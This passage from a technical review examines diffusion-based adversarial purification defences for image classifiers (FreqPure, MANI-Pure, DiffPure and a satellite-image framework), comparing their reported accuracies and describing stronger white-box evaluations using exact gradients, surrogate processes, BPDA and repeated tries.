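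| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.19 | 89.06 | 87.89 | 78.80 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.52 | 89.84 | 87.89 | 82.32 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255, ResNet-50 | 71.88 | – | 59.77 | 39.11 |

With the larger CIFAR-10 classifier, FreqPure again trails adversarial training by about four points under the l-infinity budget. Under AutoAttack in this setting, FreqPure scores 78.13% and Bai and colleagues' purifier scores 79.10%. These figures come from a table by Pei and colleagues and contradict their claim that FreqPure leads other purifiers by 1.76 points.

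FreqPure leads clearly under the l2 budget, by 9.1 points with the smaller classifier and 5.6 with the larger. A perturbation of l2 size 0.5 is less than a third as long as a full l-infinity perturbation, so the generative model has much less to remove. At ᾱ = 0.9, the l2 perturbation is about three times as long as the standard deviation of the noise along its direction, compared with about ten times for the l-infinity perturbation.

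FreqPure's l2 lead depends on which attack the comparison uses. With the larger classifier, the best adversarially trained network has 89.62% accuracy under PGD, above FreqPure's 87.89%. It falls behind only because AutoAttack, which works well against a fixed network, lowers its accuracy to 82.32%. If a stronger attack on the purifier lowered FreqPure's PGD score by the same 7.3 points, the lead would disappear.

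FreqPure has its largest lead on ImageNet, where it is 20.7 points ahead of the best adversarially trained network and 3.2 ahead of the next purifier. However, this was also its least thorough test. Pei and colleagues used only PGD, with 20 steps instead of the 200 used on CIFAR-10. Results on CIFAR-10 varied by 30 points between attacks, so a single short attack can't establish how robust FreqPure is on larger images.

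These results come from a revised paper. Pei and colleagues posted the first version on 2 May 2025 and a third on 11 June, with a notice on its first page that the experimental results had been updated. The revision is incomplete, because two sentences in the June version give different results for ImageNet. One sentence puts FreqPure ahead by 0.53 points in clean accuracy and 3.52 in robust accuracy. A later one puts it 2.1 points behind in clean accuracy and 3.23 ahead in robust accuracy, and only these later figures match the table. The abstract in the ICML proceedings, like the June version, says that FreqPure significantly outperforms most current defences, but it gives no numbers. Anyone who quotes an accuracy for FreqPure should therefore name the version.

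### How much the two frequency steps add

Pei and colleagues measured the effect of each correction by switching them off separately. They used WideResNet-28-10 and attacked it only with AutoAttack at 8/255. The values are percentages.

| Frequency steps in use | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.79 | 71.68 |
| Amplitude only | 89.07 | 77.35 |
| Phase only | 91.41 | 76.17 |
| Both | 92.19 | 77.35 |

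With both steps turned off, FreqPure differs from Lee and Kim's purifier only in the number of time steps. Changing that number alone raised clean accuracy from 90.16% to 91.79% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 70.47% to 71.68%.

Each frequency step alone improves accuracy under AutoAttack by about five points, but once FreqPure copies the amplitude, constraining the phase adds no further robustness. Pei and colleagues write that removing either step affects both clean and robust accuracy, yet robust accuracy stays at 77.35% without the phase step.

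The phase step does help on clean pictures when the amplitude step is also on, raising accuracy from 89.07% to 92.19%. A plausible reason is that copying only the amplitude can move a component further from the input's. Suppose the input's coefficient has amplitude 12, and the model's estimate has amplitude 9 and a phase that is wrong by 2 radians. The distance between them is 17.7, and raising the estimate's amplitude to 12 without correcting its phase increases this to 20.2. Holding the phase close to the input's prevents such errors at the lowest frequencies.

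The clean results give little support to the claim that ordinary diffusion purifiers damage pictures excessively. If the claim were true, restoring the coarse content should have raised clean accuracy noticeably, but using both steps raises it by only 0.4 points over using neither, or about two pictures out of 512.

The results for visual similarity are more favourable to FreqPure. Pei and colleagues compared purified pictures with the clean originals using DINO, a network that summarises an image as a list of features. A similarity of 1 means that the features point in the same direction. For attacked pictures, similarity was 0.877 with FreqPure, 0.820 with DiffPure and 0.805 with Lee and Kim's purifier. For clean pictures, the values were 0.917, 0.887 and 0.860. By this measure, FreqPure's output stays closer to the original picture, although this helps the classifier little when there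 is no attack.

The 5.7-point gain under AutoAttack could mean that the corrections help the classifier with attacked pictures, or that they make AutoAttack's search, which already works poorly against this kind of defence, less effective. Under PGD, FreqPure is 3.6 points more accurate than Lee and Kim's purifier, but part of that difference may come from the different number of time steps. The ablation can't separate these effects because it leaves out PGD, the attack that lowers FreqPure's accuracy most.

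## Purifiers that adapt the noise or also correct features (2025 and 2026)

FreqPure changes how a diffusion model reconstructs a picture, but it still first adds noise of the same strength to every pixel. MANI-Pure, published in September 2025, keeps FreqPure's reconstruction and varies the strength of the noise. A 2026 framework for satellite images adds a correction inside the classifier for any perturbation the purifier leaves behind.

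### Weighting the noise by magnitude

Most diffusion purifiers use one noise level for all pictures. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, chooses the level separately for each picture. MANI-Pure (MANI stands for magnitude-adaptive noise injection) also varies the noise within a picture.

According to *MANI-Pure*, uniform noise requires a bad compromise, because strong noise destroys coarse content and weak noise leaves high-frequency perturbations in place. The paper cites Yin and colleagues for the claim that perturbations concentrate at high frequencies, but Yin's group measured an even spectrum for perturbations on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Uniform noise also has an even spectrum, so it already does the most relative damage to fine components.

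MANI-Pure prepares the noise in five steps:

1. It takes the Fourier transform of the attacked input.
2. It divides the spectrum into n bands (eight in the best setting) and computes the average magnitude Mᵢ in each.
3. It gives band i the weight wᵢ = 1/(Mᵢ^γ + ε₀), where γ controls how sharply the weights differ and ε₀ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It applies an inverse Fourier transform to the weights, which produces a map W with one value per pixel.
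5. It multiplies ordinary random noise by W, pixel by pixel, and adds the result to the faded picture.

With ⊙ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · (W ⊙ ε)

The table shows the weights, ignoring ε₀, for three bands with average magnitudes of 8, 2 and 1. Clean accuracy was highest at γ = 1.6, but MANI-Pure describes 1.8 as the better compromise between clean and robust accuracy.

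| Band | Average magnitude | Weight, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 0.125 | 0.024 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.5 | 0.287 |
| High | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 1.8, the high band has 42 times the weight of the low band. The rule depends only on magnitude, and high frequencies get large weights because photographs have little energy there.

MANI-Pure computes the magnitudes from the attacked picture, so the perturbation affects the weight of the band it falls in. If it raises the high band's average magnitude from 1 to 1.3, that band's weight falls from 1 to 0.62. BayesShrink has the same weakness in pixel deflection, where a stronger perturbation lowers the threshold meant to remove it.

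*MANI-Pure* adds noise for 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 time steps, which gives ᾱ ≈ 0.90 under its schedule, and then reconstructs the picture in five steps, guided by FreqPure's amplitude and phase corrections. Its phase formula clips the estimate's phase to a range around the input's, which avoids the mistake in FreqPure's printed formula. However, its pseudocode computes the noisy picture and then starts the reconstruction from pure noise, as FreqPure's does. Run as written, this would discard the weighted noise, so the experiments presumably started from the noisy picture.

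### What the pixel map does to the noise

The stated aim is to put more noise into vulnerable frequency bands. Multiplying noise by a pixel map can't do this. If each pixel p receives independent noise of strength W(p), the expected energy of the noise at frequency (u, v) is

Σ W(p)²

summed over all pixels, with no dependence on u or v. The map decides which places get more noise, but on average the noise remains equally strong at every frequency.

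For example, a row of four pixels has three distinct frequencies: a constant level, a single wave and an alternating pattern. With the weights 0.024, 0.287 and 1 from the table, the inverse transform gives a map of 0.40, −0.24, 0.11 and −0.24. The minus signs make no difference because the noise is symmetric. The first pixel receives noise about three and a half times as strong as the third, but the expected energy of the noise is 0.29 at all three frequencies. To concentrate the noise in the high band, MANI-Pure would have to multiply the noise's Fourier coefficients by the weights. The expected energies at the three frequencies would then be in the ratio 0.0006 to 0.08 to 1.

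The picture's content also doesn't explain why the first pixel gets the most noise. The weights record how strong each band is but not where its content lies, so the map would be the same if the object moved to another corner. *MANI-Pure* describes the purified pictures as having smaller changes in smooth backgrounds and larger ones in detailed regions. A program could produce this pattern if it multiplied the picture's own Fourier coefficients by the weights before the inverse transform, since the resulting map would be large near edges. MANI-Pure would then be adapting the noise to locations in the picture, which may well be useful, but the noise spectrum would still be flat.

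The formulas also don't control the overall strength of the noise. Nothing rescales W, so in the four-pixel example the average variance is only 7% of that of ordinary noise. A diffusion model learns to remove a particular amount of noise at each time step. Less noise usually means higher clean accuracy, so weaker noise alone could produce some of MANI-Pure's gains. The experiments don't include a control that uses uniform noise with the same total energy.

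The same doubt applies to a comparison between the injected noise and actual perturbations. MANI-Pure reports a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) of 0.1628 for the weighted noise and 0.4988 for uniform noise. At ᾱ = 0.90, uniform noise is about five times as strong as an 8/255 perturbation in any one pixel, so weakening it would probably bring its distribution closer to that of the perturbations. Noise also does not necessarily cancel a perturbation that it resembles.

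### Accuracy by classifier and attack

Most of the tests use CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text. It classifies a picture by finding the class description that best matches it, without training on the test set's classes. CLIP's ViT-L/14 version is a vision transformer, and its RN50 and RN101 versions are convolutional. The other two classifiers are ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and ResNet-50 networks.

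The table gives *MANI-Pure*'s accuracies in per cent, measured on 512 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 ImageNet images. Attacks use an l-infinity budget unless another type is stated. The l-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and the l2 budget is 0.5 on both. PGD and BPDA run for 10 steps with 10 random draws per step.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean, no defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA | PGD, l2 | AutoAttack, l2 |
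|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.73 | 94.14 | 91.02 | 92.19 | 88.67 | 92.58 | 93.16 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP RN50 | 69.92 | 65.23 | 61.91 | 62.70 | 60.16 | 62.50 | 64.84 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP RN101 | 78.32 | 71.88 | 68.75 | 69.43 | 69.53 | 70.12 | 70.12 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 96.48 | 92.57 | 61.32 | 78.69 | – | – | – |
| "CIFAR-10", ResNet-50 | 76.01 | 70.31 | 60.03 | 61.79 | – | – | – |
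| ImageNet, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 74.90 | 73.10 | 67.30 | 68.90 | 67.30 | 70.80 | 70.90 |

The ResNet-50 row probably shows ImageNet results, despite its label. An accuracy of 76.01% is normal for that network on ImageNet, and the published table also lists FreqPure at 59.77% under PGD, the same figure that Pei and colleagues gave for ImageNet. This is also the only comparison in which MANI-Pure is clearly less accurate than FreqPure, at 61.79% against 63.49% under AutoAttack.

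According to its abstract, MANI-Pure brings clean accuracy to within 0.59 points of the undefended classifier. That figure is for ViT-L/14 on CIFAR-10, and it amounts to three images out of 512. The gap is 3.91 points for WideResNet and 6.44 for RN101.

Several of MANI-Pure's claimed leads are smaller against the strongest rival in the same table. Its 2.15-point gain under AutoAttack is over CLIPure, a purifier that works on CLIP's internal representation, but FreqPure was only 1.37 points behind. On ImageNet under BPDA, MANI-Pure's claimed lead over all the alternatives is 3.8 points, but it beats OSCP, which scored 66.00%, by 1.3 points.

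### How far the attacks tested the weighting

*MANI-Pure* calls its attacks adaptive but doesn't say whether their gradients passed through the weighting. This was possible, because the average magnitude and its power have usable derivatives wherever the magnitudes aren't zero. An attacker could also treat the weight map W as fixed and recompute it at every step, which is simpler and probably not much less accurate, since W depends on averages over many coefficients. But the gradients would then not account for how changing the input could make W send less noise to the places where the perturbation needs to survive.

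The results give reason to doubt that the attacks on CLIP had good gradients even through the rest of the purifier. PGD lowered MANI-Pure's accuracy by 3 points with ViT-L/14, from 94.14% to 91.02%, but by 31 points with WideResNet, which had nearly the same clean accuracy. CLIP isn't robust on its own, since PGD reduced the undefended ViT-L/14's accuracy to 2.15%.

BPDA also did more damage than PGD in the ViT-L/14 test, although PGD should be the stronger attack when its gradients are accurate. PGD was stronger when Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure. In the CLIP tests, however, FreqPure scored 90.17% under PGD and 87.89% under BPDA. *NADD* (2026), which describes another diffusion purifier with altered noise, criticises an earlier defence for masking the diffusion model's gradients, because a white-box attacker would not face that restriction.

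To justify using only ten PGD steps, the *MANI Pure supplement* plots accuracy for 10 to 200 steps, and the defended accuracies barely change. The attack may have converged within ten steps, or its gradients may not point in a useful direction, in which case more steps wouldn't help. Repeating the test with a much larger perturbation budget would separate the two explanations, because a working attack should then drive accuracy to zero.

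The l2 version of PGD appears to have had a more basic problem, which is that its steps were too small to use the full budget. The supplement gives a step size of 0.007 for all attacks unless otherwise specified. If that is also the l2 length of each step, ten steps change an image by at most 0.07, a seventh of the budget. This would explain why even undefended CLIP kept 55.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l2 PGD, while AutoAttack with the same budget reduced it to 0%.

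AutoAttack was also a poor test of MANI-Pure, because the paper used the standard version, which doesn't average over random draws, and the purifier is random. Based on this test, the paper claims first place in robust accuracy on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Its 92.19% is more than 20 points above the best adversarially trained network in its table, but a comparison under AutoAttack favours the random purifier, as it did for FreqPure.

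The WideResNet test is more informative. There, MANI-Pure scores 61.32% under PGD, below the 63.38% that the best adversarially trained network of the same kind kept under its strongest attack. MANI-Pure leads FreqPure by 1.93 points, or about ten pictures, but even this lead is uncertain. The scores for FreqPure and the other purifiers almost exactly match those published by Pei and colleagues, who used PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws. The stated settings for MANI-Pure are 10 steps and 10 draws. If both descriptions are right, MANI-Pure faced a much weaker attack than the other purifiers did.

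Protecting coarse content twice, through the weighting and FreqPure's corrections, also carries an untested risk. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack using low-frequency changes reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That attack had no ordinary l-infinity or l2 budget, so the result isn't comparable with those above, and the test didn't include MANI-Pure.

### Separating the noise from the frequency guidance

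The most useful experiment in *MANI-Pure* adds the weighted noise to four existing purifiers. DDPM++ is plain diffusion purification with uniform noise, so it is the natural baseline for MANI-Pure. The table shows how many percentage points the weighted noise adds to each purifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ViT-L/14 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | +1.20 | +1.27 | +1.56 | +0.47 |
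| DDPM++ | +0.97 | +1.56 | +0.78 | +0.20 |
| Lee and Kim | +4.10 | +1.76 | +1.95 | +1.56 |
| FreqPure | +2.37 | +0.85 | +1.37 | +0.78 |

Accuracy rises in all 16 comparisons, which makes chance unlikely even though the individual gains are small. Adding the weighted noise to FreqPure raises accuracy by 0.85 points under PGD, or about four pictures, and by 2.37 points on clean pictures. Adding FreqPure's corrections to DDPM++ has a much larger effect, raising accuracy by 5.40 points under PGD and by 5.44 points on clean pictures.

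A separate ablation switches the weighted noise and the frequency guidance on and off, but it mixes two baselines. The row with neither matches DiffPure, while the row with only the weighted noise matches DDPM++ with that noise. MANI-Pure reports a combined gain of 5.47 points in robust accuracy and says that the two parts together achieve substantially more than either alone. In its ablation, the frequency guidance alone gives 4.62 points and the noise alone gives 0.78, for a sum of 5.40. The effects on robust accuracy therefore add almost exactly, and about five sixths of the total comes from FreqPure.

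Image quality follows the same pattern. The structural similarity between purified and clean CIFAR-10 pictures was 0.834 with DiffPure, 0.917 with FreqPure and 0.927 with MANI-Pure. The weighting adds negligible computation compared with running the diffusion model, so an operator who already uses FreqPure would lose little by trying it. However, all these gains come from the CLIP tests, whose attacks were probably weak. The tests show that the weighting helps the classifier recognise purified pictures, but not whether it makes an informed attack harder.

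### Pixels and features in satellite images

*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, describes a framework that classifies satellite or aerial pictures by the kind of scene they show, such as forest or river. The paper uses "dual-domain" differently, to mean the picture's pixels and the classifier's features, which are the numbers its layers compute from the picture. Frequency processing takes place inside the pixel stage.

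Its abbreviation, DDAP, also belongs to an unrelated method with nearly the opposite purpose. Dual-Domain Anti-Personalization, introduced in *DDAP* (2024), alternately perturbs the pixels and cosine coefficients of people's photographs so that image generators can't learn to reproduce their faces.

Purification suits satellite work because one purifier can serve the many different programs that analyse the same images. *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023) mentions earlier examples, including a convolutional denoiser trained with a loss that takes the classification task into account, and a generative network that searches for the perturbation. Both work only on the input image.

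The pixel stage of the 2026 framework is a diffusion purifier built around a two-stream U-Net. It combines spectral filtering that adapts to each image with constraints that keep the result consistent across domains, in order to reduce high-frequency responses dominated by the perturbation while keeping structural detail. This is difficult in aerial images, where fine texture may distinguish an orchard from a meadow, and a fixed low-pass filter would remove that texture along with the perturbation.

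*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* includes a feature stage because restoring pixels may leave some of the perturbation behind, and this remainder can grow as the classifier extracts features until it changes the label. For example, if a purifier removes 80% of a perturbation of size 1 and each of ten layers enlarges the remainder by 20%, the remaining 0.2 grows to 1.24 by the tenth layer.

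Liao and colleagues tried to prevent this error amplification by training their denoiser on the classifier's responses. The satellite framework instead applies a method called adversarial vulnerable channel dropout to the classifier while it is running.

The method first models how the features in the classifier's early layers are normally distributed. It uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a distribution as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped ones:

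p(s) = Σₖ πₖ · N(s; μₖ, Σₖ)

Here s is a list of feature statistics for one picture, πₖ is the weight of the k-th bell shape, and μₖ and Σₖ are its centre and spread. For each new picture, the method computes a shift score that measures how far the picture's statistics lie from this model. A natural choice for this score would be −log p(s), which is large when the statistics are unusual for a normal picture.

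The method then gives each channel a probability of being switched off, based on the picture's shift score and the channel's vulnerability to perturbations. For example, if the probability were the product of the two, each scaled from 0 to 1, then at a shift score of 0.5 a channel with vulnerability 0.8 would have a 40% chance of being switched off, and one with vulnerability 0.1 would have a 5% chance. With a shift score near zero, almost all channels would stay on, so the correction would only slightly reduce accuracy on normal pictures.

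This depends on clean pictures still looking normal after purification. A diffusion model changes them too, and its typical errors could raise their shift scores. Fitting the mixture model to features of purified clean pictures would avoid this.

The framework's developers tested it on UCM and AID, two standard collections of labelled aerial scenes, with several classifiers and types of attack. They report consistent improvements in robustness and a favourable balance between clean and robust accuracy. The abstract omits the accuracies, the perturbation budgets and whether the attackers knew about either stage, so these claims can't yet be compared with the figures for FreqPure or MANI-Pure. Measuring how much the feature stage adds to the purifier would also require an ablation.

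An adaptive attack on the framework would have two new things to deal with. One is the random dropout, which the attacker can average over with EOT, as Athalye and colleagues did against stochastic activation pruning. Here the averaging would have to cover the diffusion model's noise as well, which makes the attack more expensive. The other is the shift score S. The mixture model is differentiable, so an attacker can look for a perturbation that raises the classification loss while keeping the score low, by maximising

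L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · S(x + δ)

where f is the whole system and λ sets the importance of staying unnoticed. If such perturbations exist within the budget, the early features look normal and the second stage leaves nearly every channel on.

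## Stronger white-box tests of diffusion purifiers

The published scores of FreqPure and MANI-Pure vary widely with the attack, and both systems build on diffusion purifiers that other researchers have since tested with stronger attacks. DiffPure, the standard purifier, had a published accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Three groups using better gradients measured between 42% and 48%, and accuracy falls further if the attacker can submit the same image several times. None of the main re-tests included a frequency-guided purifier, so they provide only indirect evidence about FreqPure and MANI-Pure.

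### Why the gradient is hard to obtain

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure removes noise in 100 steps, each of which runs the diffusion model's network once. An attack with 100 PGD iterations and 20 random draws per iteration runs that network 200,000 times per picture, not counting the backward computation. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) report needing 18 minutes per picture in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*.

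Memory is the tighter limit. Backpropagation normally keeps the intermediate results of every layer until it has computed the gradient, so its memory use grows with the number of purification steps. Du and her co-authors also tested an energy-based purifier, which uses 1,500 small, noisy steps to move a picture towards regions a network has learned to associate with clean images. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory after 150 steps.

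The random noise also makes each gradient unreliable. Kassis and colleagues repeatedly computed the gradient for one picture with fresh noise and measured how much the results varied. The variation fell steeply as they averaged more draws and levelled off at around 64 draws. Earlier tests had mostly used 10 to 20.

*DiffAttack* (2023), by Kang, Song and Li, attributes the failure of earlier attacks on diffusion purifiers to unstable gradients, memory use and randomness. Overcoming these obstacles takes a lot of computation even on a small scale. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an exact-gradient attack on a weakened purifier with only nine steps. The attack ran for two days on two data-centre processors and left 14.1% of 64 images correctly classified in the worst case.

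### Exact gradients and three approximations

One reconstruction step can be written as xₜ₋₁ = D(xₜ, zₜ), where zₜ is the random noise for that step. If gₜ₋₁ is the gradient of the loss with respect to xₜ₋₁, the chain rule gives

gₜ = Jₜᵀ · gₜ₋₁

where Jₜ is the matrix of derivatives of the step. The attacker has to apply this rule 100 times to get from the purified picture back to the input. Testers have used four methods:

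- **Checkpointing** saves only the picture and the noise at each step. On the way back, the program recomputes one step at a time, applies the chain rule and discards the intermediate results. The gradient is exact, and memory for the network's internal results stays constant. Du and her co-authors found that it roughly doubled the running time.
- **The adjoint method** treats the reconstruction as a continuous process and solves a second equation that carries the gradient backwards. The solver retraces the path from its end instead of storing it. Because it works in finite steps, the retraced path drifts away from the original, and the solver evaluates the derivatives at slightly wrong pictures.
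- **The surrogate process**, which Pei and colleagues used on FreqPure, takes perhaps ten larger steps instead of 100, so its gradient is that of a slightly different purifier.
- **BPDA** with the identity function replaces the whole product of matrices by 1. The attacker then ignores which changes the purifier removes and which it reproduces.

According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the identity function approximates blurring and JPEG compression better than it approximates diffusion purifiers, which make strong, structured changes even to clean images.

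Du and her co-authors compared all four methods on DiffPure at 8/255, with WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. They purified each image 50 times and averaged the classifier's outputs. Accuracies are percentages.

| Gradient | Pictures | Clean | Under attack | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, by checkpointing | 510 | 93.33 | 41.76 | 18 |
| Surrogate process | 510 | 87.06 | 50.59 | 4 |
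| BPDA | 510 | 93.72 | 86.08 | – |
| Adjoint | 100 | 93.33 | 91.67 | 23 |

The adjoint attack barely lowered accuracy here and took longer than the exact one. The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, so the adjoint attack may be stronger than this re-run suggests. The surrogate attack came within nine points of the exact one in less than a quarter of the time, although its version of the purifier was already less accurate on clean images.

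BPDA was also much weaker than the exact gradient against the energy-based purifier, leaving 49.80% accuracy compared with 6.08%. For that test, Du and her co-authors trained a new version of the purifier with a smoother activation function. Each step of this purifier already follows a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which are zero with the original activation function. The 6.08% was therefore measured on a slightly modified version of the published system.

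### Mistakes in exact-gradient code

Checkpointing has no approximation error in principle, but its recomputed steps must match the original ones exactly. Kassis and colleagues found several mismatches in earlier implementations.

A common software library converts the starting time into its own number format, rounding it slightly differently than the checkpointing code does. The recomputed steps then call the diffusion model at slightly wrong times. The error accumulates, and over DiffPure's usual 100 steps it grew as large as the gradient.

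Another mistake affects purifiers that use the input as a guide. GDMP, for example, compares the picture with the attacked input at every step and nudges it towards that input. The input therefore influences the result through both the noisy starting picture and these comparisons, but basic checkpointing follows only the starting picture. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was more than 10,000 times as large as the correct gradient.

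MimicDiffusion, another guided purifier, starts from pure noise, so the input affects the result only through the guidance. An attack that omits the guidance gradient therefore has no useful direction to follow. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10. With the guidance gradient included, Kassis and co-authors measured 25.78%, even when the system took a majority vote over 128 runs.

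### One try and ten tries

A diffusion purifier draws new noise each time, so the same attacked picture may receive the correct label on one submission and a wrong one on the next. If a wrong label appears with probability p in each independent run, the chance of at least one wrong label in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1 and n = 10 this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Most tests of purifiers ran the final attacked picture through the purifier once. That estimates the average accuracy per run, but it can't show how the failures are distributed across pictures. Suppose one purifier fails on each picture with probability 0.1, and another always fails on a tenth of the pictures and never on the rest. The table gives their expected accuracies in per cent.

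| Purifier | One run | Correct in all ten runs | Majority of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every picture fails 10% of the time | 90 | 35 | Almost 100 |
| A tenth of the pictures always fail | 90 | 90 | 90 |

A one-run test gives both purifiers the same score. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues show that the natural estimate of security against repeated tries is on average too high when testers make fewer runs than the attacker has tries. They ran each attacked picture ten times, and the attack succeeded in some runs and failed in others for 33% to 46% of the pictures, depending on the purifier.

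Whether retries matter depends on the application. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition login needs only one success, but the operator can lock the account after several failures. A spammer can keep sending copies until one gets through, and a filter that keeps no record of earlier attempts cannot prevent this.

The all-ten score also includes errors that no attacker caused. Wang and his co-authors measured DiffPure's average accuracy on clean pictures at 90.98%, but only 76.56% of those pictures were labelled correctly in all ten runs. DiffPure's all-ten score under attack should therefore be compared with 76.56% rather than 90.98%.

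Du and her co-authors object to counting the first failure as a success for the attacker. They argue that a random purifier should be judged by its average output over many runs, as *Stochastic Security*, which Hill also co-wrote, had argued earlier. They rescored images from DiffAttack with 50 runs each and found 61.57% accuracy, compared with the published 46.88%.

The two positions are compatible because they apply to different deployments. If the operator purifies each picture once and allows retries, the attacker needs the purifier to fail only once. If the system purifies each picture several times and uses the most common label, the attacker has to change that label. Voting protects pictures on which purification fails only occasionally, but it multiplies the computing time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022), which introduced DiffPure, states that even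 a single purification took too long for real-time use.

### DiffPure's score since 2022

The original DiffPure paper claimed large improvements over earlier defences under AutoAttack, with gradients computed by the adjoint method. Lee and Kim questioned such tests in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and recommended a more reliable procedure. According to Kassis and his co-authors, Lee and Kim's surrogate process lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.28%.

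*DiffHammer* is based on a different concern, that averaging gradients over random runs can mislead the attack. Suppose half the runs fail when a pixel becomes brighter and the other half when it becomes darker. The average gradient is then near zero, although either change would defeat half the runs. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purified images and carries the result back through only one representative run. Wang and his co-authors report that this reduces computation about tenfold compared with a full calculation and lowers attack strength by at most a few points.

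Kassis and colleagues kept the standard AutoAttack and focused on computing its gradient correctly. Their tests used 256 images per dataset, and *DiffHammer*'s used 512 from CIFAR-10. The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

| Study | Gradient | Classifier | Scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | WideResNet-28-10 | One run | 70.64 |
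| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | WideResNet-28-10 | One run | 48.28 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | One run | 48.05 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | One run | 43.53 |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-28-10 | Average output of 50 runs | 41.76 |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted | WideResNet-70-16 | Average of ten runs | 42.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | Weighted | WideResNet-70-16 | Correct in all ten | 22.66 |
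| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | Majority of ten | 39.45 |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | WideResNet-70-16 | Correct in all ten | 17.19 |

The one-run results since 2023 agree fairly well, considering that each group chose its own pictures and Kassis and his co-authors allowed only ten attack iterations in that test. Randomness alone can change such scores. Du and her co-authors ran three trials on the same 60 pictures and got one-run accuracies of 48%, 57% and 58%.

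Other purifiers did no better. An attack using the exact gradient reduced GDMP's accuracy to 16.8% by majority vote and to 7.03% when all ten runs had to be correct. LM, which adjusts each image to make it more probable under the diffusion model, averaged 16.15% accuracy under DiffHammer. Du et al. measured 35.48% for a purifier that uses DDPM, the discrete form of diffusion.

DiffPure's ImageNet scores also fell. With ResNet-50 at 4/255, the original paper reported 40.93%, while Du and her co-authors measured 22% on 100 images. With WideResNet-50-2, the figures were 44.39% and 34%. With only 100 images, the standard error is four to five points, so the second drop is less certain than the first.

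### Disagreement about the best attack

*DiffHammer* and *DiffBreak* reach similar conclusions about DiffPure for different reasons. In *DiffHammer*, Wang and his co-authors found that their weighted attack reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD. They took this as evidence that random runs of the purifier often have incompatible weaknesses.

Kassis and his co-authors attribute much of that gap to a bug in DiffHammer's published code. They report that it ran the purifier in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps were larger. When they repeated the comparison with their own gradient code, DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy was 38.28% under DiffHammer and 39.45% under ordinary AutoAttack, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, DiffHammer's weighting made the attack weaker, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% under AutoAttack.

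That weakens the case for weighting but does not remove it. When all ten runs had to be correct, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, while the ordinary attack lowered it to 17.19%. Kassis et al. attribute such differences to random variation. However, the gap is 18 images out of 256, more than two standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, so chance is not an obvious explanation.

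*DiffBreak* also offers a theorem to explain why exact gradients work. According to the theorem, an attack through the purifier changes the distribution of the purifier's outputs, steering the diffusion model towards images that the classifier mislabels. This corrects the belief that a diffusion model always returns its input to the set of natural images. The theorem describes the direction in which the attack pushes but does not guarantee success within a given budget, so success has to be established by measuring accuracy.

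### Comparison with adversarial training

An adversarially trained network returns the same label every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating an attempt. The networks in the comparisons by Pei and colleagues have matching classifier designs, though not necessarily the highest scores on RobustBench. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best of them kept 63.38% accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 66.56% with WideResNet-70-16. DiffPure kept 41.76% and 39.45%, more than 20 points lower in each case, even with averaging or voting. On ImageNet at 4/255, the best adversarially trained network in the ResNet-50 comparison kept 39.11%, while DiffPure kept 22%.

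The l2 result is much closer. At a budget of 0.5, Du and her co-authors measured 77.65% for DiffPure with 50 runs per picture, about one percentage point below the 78.80% of the best adversarially trained network in Pei's comparison. Purification still helps against perturbations this small, even when the attack uses better gradients.

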